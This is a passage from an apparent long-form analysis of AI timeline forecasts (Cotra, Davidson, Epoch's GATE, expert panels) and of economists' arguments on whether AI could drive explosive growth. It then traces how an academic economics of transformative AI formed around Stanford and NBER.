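| Anchor | Median operations | Weight | Date at 2.5× a year | Date at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | 2033 | 2025 |
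| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 2043 | 2029 |
| As many parameters as bytes in the human genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2045 | 2030 |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2049 | 2031 |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 2055 | 2034 |
| All nervous systems over evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2065 | 2037 |

The horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better. It ranges from one second to about 17 minutes in the short-horizon case, and from 12 days to 32 years in the long-horizon case. Cotra considered it the largest source of uncertainty in her estimate.

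At the growth rate Cotra assumed, the most heavily weighted anchor comes within reach in 2049, close to her published median of 2050. At the actual rate, the choice of anchor matters much less, because the dates span only 12 years instead of 32 even though the requirements differ by a factor of ten trillion. The earliest date, for the lifetime anchor, has already passed without transformative AI, which fits Cotra's view that this anchor was probably too low.

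Cotra's full calculation gave about an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030. She also published a conservative median of 2090 and an aggressive one of 2040, as *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* records. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040, mainly because automating most of AI research now seemed enough to transform the world, rather than science in general, as she had previously pictured. She also thought developers could train systems for AI research on shorter tasks, which would take less compute.

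The revision was large enough to affect a donor's decisions. Her best-guess probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 18 percent in 2020 to 35 percent. In the earlier example of two grants, where the better choice changes at about 29 percent, a donor who counted arrival by 2036 as early would have switched from training students to preparing governments.

Cotra's revision mostly lowered the compute requirement, but the larger error was in the growth rate. Astral Codex Ten attributes this error to algorithmic progress, which she expected to be about 1.3 times a year but turned out to be about 3 times. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, or 1.7 times a year. She lowered that rate because she thought progress on a narrow benchmark would overstate progress on a transformative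 system, and this adjustment caused nearly a third of the shortfall. Later research found that progress looks up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and image recognition had become an easy task.

Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends," but she entered growth rates as single numbers instead of ranges. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, argued that this made the whole forecast overconfident. Her predicted date cannot be scored yet, because transformative AI has not arrived.

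Astral Codex Ten says Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. That is higher than the 2.5-fold growth implied by Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, probably because it reflects the rapid scale-up she expected before then. If spending has kept growing 2.5-fold a year, her assumption that it would grow 1.4-fold a year after 2025 was a second serious underestimate.

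### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson kept Cotra's estimates of the compute requirement and added the effect of AI on its own development. He defined takeoff as the period between AI that can automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks (by economic value) and AI that can automate all of them. His best guess was that takeoff would need 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

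He reached his estimate of the takeoff time in stages:

1. With human investment alone, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of three) a year, so crossing four orders of magnitude takes eight years.
2. A more careful model of human investment, with more bottlenecks, raises this to about 12 years.
3. Letting partly automated research speed up software, hardware and the economy cuts it to about five.
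4. Running the model many times with different inputs gives a median of about three years.

In the model, takeoff had a 10 percent chance of lasting less than ten months and a 10 percent chance of lasting more than 12 years. The model's median year for AI that can do all cognitive tasks was 2043, compared with 2053 when Davidson ran Cotra's framework.

Davidson listed several limits. The model omits the time companies need to deploy new systems, and it treats software and compute as the only inputs to AI, leaving out data. It can estimate when growth in output will reach 30 percent, but not whether AI will deceive people or escape control. The three-year estimate cannot be tested until AI reaches the 20 percent mark, and Davidson acknowledged that this share would be hard to measure.

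*Takeoff speeds update* shows how much the model's results depend on judgment. It reruns a version that had forecast full automation in 2040, with two changes. Using Epoch's faster growth rates alone moves the date to late 2034. Assuming instead that AI systems from late 2024 could automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks moves it to 2032. Making both changes moves it to late 2028, and the average date across the post's scenarios is 2030.

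The 2.5 percent is a guess that, according to the post, is hard to ground in data. Astral Codex Ten presents 2030 as the date Davidson's model gives with Epoch's numbers, and calls the episode encouraging for forecasting. But in the rerun, the measured growth rates account for only about half of the move from 2040 to 2028.

### Epoch's data and the GATE model

Epoch did much of the work behind these corrections. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, it programmed Davidson's model and ran his simulations. It later published trend data showing that the model's inputs were too slow, with training compute growing four- to fivefold a year. Epoch has also corrected estimates downward, concluding in 2022 that OpenAI's well-known analysis of compute growth had been too aggressive.

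Estimates of growth in effective compute based on Epoch's data range from 10.7 to about 12 times a year. This difference changes the time needed to close a million-fold gap by only about three months.

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (*GATE*, March 2025) combines compute trends with growth theory. In the model, investment buys compute, some of which trains AI systems that can automate more tasks, while the rest runs those systems as digital workers. The workers raise output, part of which pays for more compute. A hypothetical planner chooses the level of investment that is best for households over their lifetimes.

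With its default settings, GATE projects that world output will grow 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both helped build the model, called that extremely unlikely in *AI and explosive growth redux*. The model's planner would also have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Actual spending was around 0.2 percent of world output, judging by Epoch's statement that 10 percent would be a 50-fold increase.

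To make the model more realistic, Potlogea and Ho added uncertainty among investors, benefits that AI developers cannot capture, and workers who cannot move to other tasks. The first two changes together lowered the initial investment to 15 percent of output, which is still far above anything observed. With all three, growth reached 12 percent a year when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks.

They listed possible reasons for the gap in investment, including fear of regulation and the cost of robots, but could not tell which mattered most. They also accepted that investors might see a flaw in the model. Even so, they took the results as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. This is hard to accept, because investment is the one quantity already observed, and the model's figure for it is wrong by a factor of about 100. That gives little reason to trust its advice on how much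 to invest.

Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecast, and recommends using them to study general patterns. It had planned a detailed technical follow-up, but the last listed revision of the original paper, *GATE* (2025), is from March 2025. Epoch's economic research has continued in other directions. Its *Economic impact of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate of how many AI agents could run on the chips shipped through 2027, which is much closer to Epoch's original strength in measurement.

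### Panels of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute asks people for probabilities instead of calculating them from trends. It recruits specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of consistently accurate predictions, mostly in geopolitical tournaments. In its first large exercise, from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats such as AI and pandemics and were rewarded for both accuracy and persuasive argument.

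Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term tournament questions resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups greatly underestimated how well language models would score on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that the superforecasters were further off. The superforecasters' skill at predicting elections and wars evidently did not carry over to a field changing this quickly.

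In June 2025 the institute started a three-year panel that answers new questions every month or so. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation.

The panel's survey of April and May 2026 asked when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs no more than five times as much as human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this before 2100 and, if it happened, a median date of 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters gave a median date of 2047.

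Experts also gave a 25 percent chance of reaching that point by 2039, if it comes before 2100. Multiplying by the 80 percent gives roughly 20 percent. In the two-grant example, a donor who used this figure would train students, while one who used Cotra's 2022 figure would prepare for an emergency. The definitions differ, so both forecasts could be right, but a donor would have to decide which event matters.

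The question is about what the panel will later conclude, which is slightly different from the arrival of the technology itself. The institute had already revised its launch report, *Introducing LEAP*, after a critic showed that the report misdescribed the answers to a question framed this way.

Panelists' forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 rose somewhat over nine months. On a ten-point scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, the average went from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The institute compared only people who answered both times, so changes in membership cannot explain the increase.

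The panel also forecast METR's measure of the longest software task, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80 percent success. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added an Anthropic model that reached 3.1 hours. With more than seven months left in the year, both forecasts looked likely to be too low.

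The longer-range answers are harder to explain. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months, but going from 3.4 to eight by 2030 means doubling about every three years. Panelists may have had a reason to expect such a sharp slowdown, but cautious forecasters also produce this pattern when they accept the recent trend for a few months and then fall back on intuition. Superforecasters expected a milder slowdown, with AI reaching eight hours by 2028.

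### Which forecasts were too slow and which too fast

Forecasters have done better over one year than over several. A survey run with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asked people to predict benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion for 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts were basically right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. They were fairly close on OSWorld, which tests computer use, and on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Some respondents seem to have ignored the existing trend on Cybench and reasoned from how hard they thought the test was.

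The economic and political forecasts in that survey were worse. Respondents underestimated how fast AI revenue would grow and overestimated how much the public would care about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. These errors matter to donors because they suggest that companies will have more money, and governments will face less public pressure, than forecasters expected.

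The AI Futures Project also produced the best-known forecast that may have overestimated the pace of AI progress. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and develop superhuman systems within about two years. Their own later estimates provide a rough check on the scenario. During 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Nikola Jurkovic moved their dates for artificial general intelligence later, which suggests that events were running behind the scenario. In 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026).

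The group has also changed its method. Its original model relied on METR's task lengths to forecast when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a version that also uses revenue and the speed-up AI gives developers. The new dates are slightly earlier, and the group is somewhat more confident in them. Adding revenue is a sensible response to 2025, when it was the quantity forecasters had underestimated, but it also makes the forecast more dependent on business conditions, which can change for reasons unrelated to what AI can do.

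Economic forecasts have been much less accurate than capability forecasts, and fewer of them have been tested. Survey respondents underestimated revenue, and GATE greatly overestimated investment. The central prediction of the growth models can't be tested yet because the conditions for explosive growth, such as AI doing half or more of all work, have not been met. GATE's forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 will be the first such prediction that can be checked, though its developers already no longer stand by it.

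Better evidence may come from the Forecasting Research Institute (2026), which worked with researchers from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and three universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts of AI's economic effects from 69 leading economists, 52 specialists in AI industry and policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. As the forecasts come due, they will show whether the economists were more accurate than the other groups.

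## Economists who doubt explosive growth

Many economists expect AI to add far less to growth than the explosive-growth models imply. Some think AI will change too few tasks in the next decade to raise growth much. Others accept that it may eventually do most of the world's work, but expect the tasks it can't do to limit overall growth.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate is in Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He relied on a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that when a task becomes cheaper, the whole economy's productivity rises by the cost saving multiplied by the task's share of output. The calculation is short:

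1. In 2023, researchers judged that AI could affect about 20 percent of the tasks in the American economy.
2. Companies would find it profitable to automate about 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks.
3. AI lowers the labor cost of those tasks by about 27 percent. Labor makes up a little over half of their total cost, so the total cost falls by about 15 percent.
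4. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15 percent gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over the whole decade.

Acemoglu then lowered this estimate to roughly 0.5 percent, because the early trials had mostly tested tasks that are easy for AI. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, the productivity gain is about 0.05 percent a year, while American productivity has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1947. Output would rise more, by 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade, because companies would also invest in new equipment.

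The first two inputs are out of date. The 20 percent came from judgments about the language models of 2023, and METR has since found that the length of the software tasks that the best models can complete doubles every four to seven months. The 23 percent came from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, so it has little bearing on models that write text and code. The 27 percent has held up better. The 1.4- to 2-fold productivity gains in METR's survey amount to time savings of 29 to 50 percent, and the low end is close to Acemoglu's figure.

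Other researchers have used the same framework with different inputs. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) draws on more recent studies and counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. According to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied to Acemoglu with an estimate of 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, about ten times his.

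More optimistic inputs to the formula would still not produce explosive growth. If companies could profitably automate half of all tasks and cut their cost by 30 percent, productivity would rise by 15 percent over the decade, or about 1.4 percent a year. Even if AI made every task free, the formula would give a 100 percent gain, or about 7 percent a year. The formula counts each cost saving once and has no feedback loop in which AI speeds up research.

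*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an online reply, mainly objects that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's macroeconomic effects but leaves out the most important channels. The objection is fair. His method may be sensible for estimating what AI tools will do for ordinary businesses over ten years, but it can't help a donor decide how likely automated research is or what would follow from it.

### How the slowest task limits the rest

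The other sceptical argument applies even if AI can do research. It depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another in production. If the elasticity is above 1, plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another, but if it is below 1, every task is essential and the slowest one limits total output.

Suppose production needs two equally important tasks and the elasticity is 0.5. The formula is then:

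output = 1 / (½ ÷ task 1 + ½ ÷ task 2)

The same formula gives the average speed of a journey with two legs of equal length. If both tasks start with a productivity of 1, output is 1. Making the first task ten times as productive raises output to 1.82, and making it infinitely productive raises output only to 2, because the second task still takes as long as before.

Jones and Tonetti, both economists at Stanford, give a general version. If AI makes a set of tasks infinitely productive, and those tasks account for a share *s* of the economy's costs, then:

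new output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity. The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

| Work that AI makes infinitely productive | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2 percent of output) | 1.007 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (a third of output) | 1.14 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of the economy | 1.26 | 2 | 8 |

The argument depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is hard to measure. At an elasticity of 1, every entry would be infinite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They also cite a 2025 estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, but that is for substitution between capital and labor, which in their model differs from substitution between tasks once companies can automate more work.

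### Bottlenecks in the economy

Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a 2017 paper. They found that growth could in principle explode if AI automated all production and all research. But if some essential tasks remain hard to improve, those tasks limit how fast the economy grows.

Their argument builds on the economist William Baumol's "cost disease". When an industry becomes very productive, its prices fall and people spend a smaller share of their income on its products, so less productive industries gradually make up more of the economy. In a 2021 review of Davidson's explosive-growth report, Benjamin Jones gave the example of an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Agriculture was once about half of American output and is now a couple of percent, so further gains like that barely affect economic growth.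 The cost of computing has improved by more than 30 percent a year for decades, yet productivity growth seems to have slowed.

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much past growth came from automation. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, and that most productivity growth came from moving tasks from people to machines. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023.

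They then projected two versions of the model. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of the whole private economy. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

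If AI could never do 5 percent of tasks, perfect automation of the other 95 percent would multiply output by about 3.6 at an elasticity of 0.3. Growth would then fall back to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. They suggest that people may keep some tasks for decades, such as running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

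The paper is less sceptical than its reputation suggests. Jones and Tonetti mainly dispute how quickly growth would accelerate. In the slower version, growth eventually reaches about 19 percent a year if the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking toward zero.

Their estimates of past automation are also fragile. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far companies had automated each one over the decades, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation was half as fast as they measured, the estimated lead of machines over people in the private economy falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

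People who expect explosive growth reply that the past is a poor guide to how fast AI will automate work. The blogger Bayesian Investor, who had heard Charles Jones speak, predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), mainly because he expects automation much earlier than Jones does. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

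A stronger reply is that bottlenecks can shrink quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this for AI research with an elasticity of 0.61. However much AI labor a company has, the tasks that only people can do limit its research output, but that limit rises almost sixfold each time the share of those tasks halves. Progress can therefore keep accelerating without full automation if the human share falls fast enough. Davidson and colleagues found the same for their network of research sectors. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, each halving would raise the limit only about 2.7-fold, so automation would have to move faster to have the same effect.

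Economists who doubt explosive growth can still think AI is dangerous. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones argues that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its risks forward, since someone who wants to do harm only has to break one link. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering could help an attacker hack the financial system long before it made the economy much richer. A donor who fully accepted the bottleneck argument could therefore still have good reason to fund work on AI misuse.

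### Whether compute limits automated research

The same argument applies inside AI companies. Developers need both researchers for ideas and compute to test them. If the two are poor substitutes for each other, a million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would spend most of their time waiting for experiments, and the software explosion described earlier would stall.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying much more compute per employee, compute and labor are good substitutes. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which is high enough that compute would not stop an explosion. It means that a 1 percent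 rise in the relative cost of labor went with about 2.6 percent more compute per employee.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. Researchers may need to test ideas on models close in size to the best ones, which have grown enormously. The second version therefore uses the number of such experiments a company can run as the input, and the cost of each experiment has risen faster than wages. The estimated elasticity drops to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require new ideas to get easier to find as technology improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

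The data aren't enough to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked figures on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it implies that the number of experiments never changed.

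Tadepalli looks at a different use of compute, running the automated researchers themselves. His model requires AI both to become able to do a growing share of research tasks and to do more work per chip. If AI takes on more tasks without doing more work per chip, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. If it only does more work per chip, the tasks that need people become the bottleneck. Each kind of progress has its own version of the returns to research, and both must exceed 1.

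He estimates the first at 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22) and work per chip at 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49 percent of his simulations, and uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty in the outcome. These results leave out the compute that companies need for training and experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's second version is right, the true probability would be much lower than 49 percent.

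Automation might also change which research gets done. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) model companies that choose between safe, incremental projects and risky, radical ones. In their model, a little automation can make radical projects more attractive, but with too much, rivals replace inventions too quickly for radical ones to be profitable, and companies return to small improvements. They also cite a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 in which researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5 percent. An increase in papers is therefore weak evidence of an equal increase in discovery.

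### Wages, power and the purpose of growth

Labor economists usually ask who will do the work and what they will earn. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out the standard account in 2019, and Bazzichi and colleagues summarize it. Automation takes tasks away from workers, but it also makes production cheaper, which can raise demand for the work people still do. New tasks that people do better than machines may also appear. Wages and employment depend on the balance of these effects, so productivity can rise without workers gaining in proportion.

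In 2025, Restrepo considered the extreme case in which AI can do any job with enough compute. Wages then converge on the cost of the compute needed to do the same work, and labor's share of income falls toward zero. If that compute cost $15,000 a year, as Erdil and Besiroglu calculated, a full-time worker could not expect to earn much more, and that limit would fall as chips got cheaper. The economy could be growing explosively at the same time.

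Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds that people may keep doing physical work for much longer than cognitive work, because controlling a body in real time takes far more compute than reasoning. In his example, AI takes over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92, and in between workers keep half of all income. But he assumes that AI compute grows by only 22 percent a year. If it kept doubling every ten months, as AI chips recently have, the 80-year gap would shrink to about 19 years.

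In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the Nobel prize with him, argue that new technology has brought broad prosperity only when workers and voters had enough influence to claim a share of the gains and companies used it to make workers more useful. In the first decades of Britain's industrial revolution, output rose but most workers' wages barely did. On this view, companies and governments choose what kind of AI to build and whom it will serve, and a growth model with a fixed path of automation leaves out those choices.

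Post-growth economists oppose treating higher output as an aim for rich countries, and want to judge economies by human wellbeing, equality and environmental limits. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) think explosive growth could itself be a catastrophe, because they doubt that new technology could cut pollution and resource use as fast as output rose. They propose capping resource use, sharing ownership of AI, and favoring tools over autonomous agents.

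They also argue that building advanced AI in a growth-seeking economy would amount to training it to pursue endless growth. This is a leap, since companies mostly train models to complete tasks and satisfy users. Their point about incentives is better, because companies competing for profit and speed have reasons to neglect safety, as anyone worried about an AI race would agree.

### Which sceptics the donors engaged

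Open Philanthropy sought out sceptical growth economists early. The academic economists Charles Jones, Benjamin Jones, Dietrich Vollrath and Paul Gaggl were among those who commented on its *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021). Charles Jones and Benjamin Jones, two of the three economists who wrote the original bottleneck paper, therefore had a chance to criticize the donor's main work on growth.

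In his review, Benjamin Jones declined to give a probability but thought 30 percent growth very unlikely. Davidson had argued that growth had already risen tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, so another tenfold rise was conceivable. Jones replied that this ratio depends on a very uncertain figure for ancient growth, and that history shows only that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points. If ancient growth had been 0.03 percent, the same logic would make 300 percent growth plausible. He added that 30 percent growth would make people roughly 1,000 times richer within 25 years, which would require replacing nearly all equipment and infrastructure very quickly. Even an automated researcher might have to wait years for a bigger particle collider to test its theories.

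In his reply, Davidson agreed that the ratio was sensitive and said he would lean on it less. But he noted that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's reasoning to rule out today's 3 percent growth. He also argued that output could increase greatly with little new infrastructure. Some people already spend $1 million a year, about 100 times the world's average income, so giving everyone the same goods would equal 18 years of 30 percent growth. But rich people spend much of their money on things that can't be multiplied easily, such as land in good locations and other people's time, which weakens the argument.

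The criticism did not persuade Davidson to adopt Jones's view, but he treated it as a serious possibility in his published estimates. He put the probability of AI-driven explosive growth this century at 10 percent or more. He gave a probability of 25 percent or more that growth would slow, with the world economy taking about 50 years to double by 2100.

Growth economists and donor-funded researchers have kept talking since then. Jones and Tonetti presented their paper at METR and thank Trammell for comments. Tadepalli, who works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thanks Davidson, Trammell and a METR researcher. The two groups can argue productively because they use nearly the same equations and disagree mostly about the numbers.

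There is much less evidence of such exchanges with the other schools, apart from Erdil and Besiroglu's brief discussion of institutions. Post-growth economists had barely written about AI before 2026, as O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge, so donors had little work to respond to.

In 2021, Benjamin Jones raised the political objection that owners of existing equipment and workers with threatened skills would try to block new technology, as they already do at ordinary rates of growth. Davidson answered that people could sign off on work that AI had done, and that places with looser rules would prosper and others would copy them. But the example of richer countries has not been enough for most of the world's people. Jones had already noted that they live in countries that have not managed to use existing technology, and that consume 5 to 20 times less than the richest countries, or even 100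 times less.

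## Building an academic economics of transformative AI

When Open Philanthropy asked academic economists to comment on Davidson's growth report in 2021, few of their colleagues were working on the question it addressed. Economists had written about AI for several years, but mostly about software that automates particular tasks. Anton Korinek was among the few who studied machines that could replace people altogether. He told Sablik (2025) that almost nobody took that possibility seriously until very recently.

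In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement warning that AI could transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, and much faster. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) quotes Acemoglu, who produced the best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity, among its supporters. AI risk donors funded some of the work that preceded the statement, as did others.

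### Two starting points

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) is a network of American economists that runs conferences and circulates papers before journals publish them. It held its first conference on the economics of AI in 2017. The book that followed in 2019 dealt mainly with narrow systems that excel at specific tasks, according to *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. But the book included the bottleneck paper by Aghion and his co-authors, and a chapter in which Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz asked what would happen to incomes if machines replaced workers.

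Economists at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute came to the subject from effective altruism. The institute, which was partly funded by Open Philanthropy and closed in 2025, brought philosophers and economists together to study how to do the most good. Trammell was an affiliate while completing his doctorate, according to Stanford HAI's *Philip Trammell*. In 2020 the institute circulated the first version of his and Korinek's review of growth models. NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek's summary of his research, lists the review as an NBER working paper from October 2023.

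Some of the institute's research was awkward for people who wanted to slow AI development. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies care more about safety and can spend more on it. Faster growth might therefore shorten the dangerous period and lower total risk, even if it raised risk temporarily.

In 2022 and 2023 Trammell ran a summer course in Oxford on economic theory relevant to effective altruism. Korinek became affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began at Oxford and depends heavily on AI risk donors. Open Philanthropy also paid $16,587 for a retreat where economics doctoral students would plan research on mechanism design for AI safety. Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result.

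### The move to Stanford

The two groups came together at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Erik Brynjolfsson directs. Some participants in the Stanford workshop that Open Philanthropy supported may also have attended a March 2024 workshop at Asilomar, in California, which contributed to a research agenda that Brynjolfsson wrote with Korinek and the Toronto economist Ajay Agrawal. Trammell and Halperin worked as research assistants on the 2024 draft, which the Stanford lab funded.

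Trammell then moved to Stanford and rebuilt the AI part of his Oxford course for a wider group of economists. The new course ran for two weeks in August 2025. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, 32 of the course's 48 students were in an economics doctoral program or about to start one. Charles Jones and Brynjolfsson gave guest lectures.

The syllabus began with task and growth models familiar to macroeconomists, including Acemoglu's estimate and the bottleneck papers. The last six of its 20 lectures covered AI safety, social welfare, the trade-off between growth and existential risk (two lectures), governance, and choosing humanity's future. Their readings included philosophical arguments for giving great weight to people in the far future, which few economics departments teach.

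Students said afterward that they wanted a clearer link between the effects of AI that economists can observe today and models of what might happen later. The lab did not run the course in 2026, so it has directly reached only those 48 people so far.

### The nine challenges

The draft agenda in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal 2024) shows how much the economists borrowed from Open Philanthropy. It takes its definition of transformative AI from Karnofsky and, citing Davidson's report, lists growth of at least 30 percent a year as a possible marker.

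The final version, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal 2025), uses its own definition in place of the earlier one. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarizes it as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. If that average is about 1 percent a year, the new threshold is 3 to 5 percent, which is enormous by ordinary standards but far short of explosive growth. An economist who thinks Davidson's scenario is fantasy can accept this definition, which probably helped the agenda reach the mainstream.

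The agenda sets out nine "Grand Challenges" containing 21 questions, five more than the draft. The Japanese blogger himaginary (2025) lists them all in *転換的なAIの経済学のための研究計画*. The table gives an example from each challenge and the closest matching chapter in the NBER volume that followed.

| Challenge | Example of a question | Closest chapter topic |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | What will hold growth back? | AI as a supply of "genius on demand" |
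| Innovation | Which fields of discovery will change most? | Bottlenecks in research and development |
| Income distribution | What will happen to wages and safety nets? | Wages when AI can do any job |
| Decision-making power | Could a few companies or countries gain most economic power? | Market concentration; central planning with AI |
| Geoeconomics | How will trade and global security change? | Harm to countries that import AI |
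| Information | Will AI spread insight or confusion? | Falling incentives to produce original information |
| Safety and alignment | How should society weigh benefits against catastrophic risks? | Spending to reduce existential risk |
| Meaning and well-being | What gives people purpose if machines do the work? | Purpose beyond paid work |
| Transition dynamics | How can societies prepare for sudden mass unemployment? | Which workers can adapt |

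Two of the challenges, decision-making power and safety, are the main concerns of AI risk donors, and the agenda presents both in terms that fit within economics. Brynjolfsson and colleagues begin the draft's discussion of power with Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner can gather all the knowledge scattered among shopkeepers, carpenters and farmers. If AI makes gathering such knowledge easy, large companies or governments may be able to manage much more from the center. They warn that economic power tends to bring political power, so a more efficient system could also leave people less free.

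On safety, the draft describes a race in which the fastest developer gets the reward while everyone shares the danger. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the decision, and they have long experience correcting externalities with taxes, liability and regulation. Those remedies work only if a government can set and enforce them, and nobody has that authority when the race is between countries.

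### The NBER workshop and volume

The agenda's three authors organized an NBER workshop at Stanford on September 18 and 19, 2025. Brynjolfsson opened it by asking participants to suspend disbelief, assume that something like a "country of geniuses in a data center" already existed, and work out what it would mean for their own specialty. The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

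Asking economists to assume that transformative AI arrives was a sensible way to get specialists in tax or labor markets to take part, since they did not have to defend a forecast they had no expertise to make. The 16 studies in the resulting volume therefore describe what would follow from transformative AI and are not evidence that it is coming.

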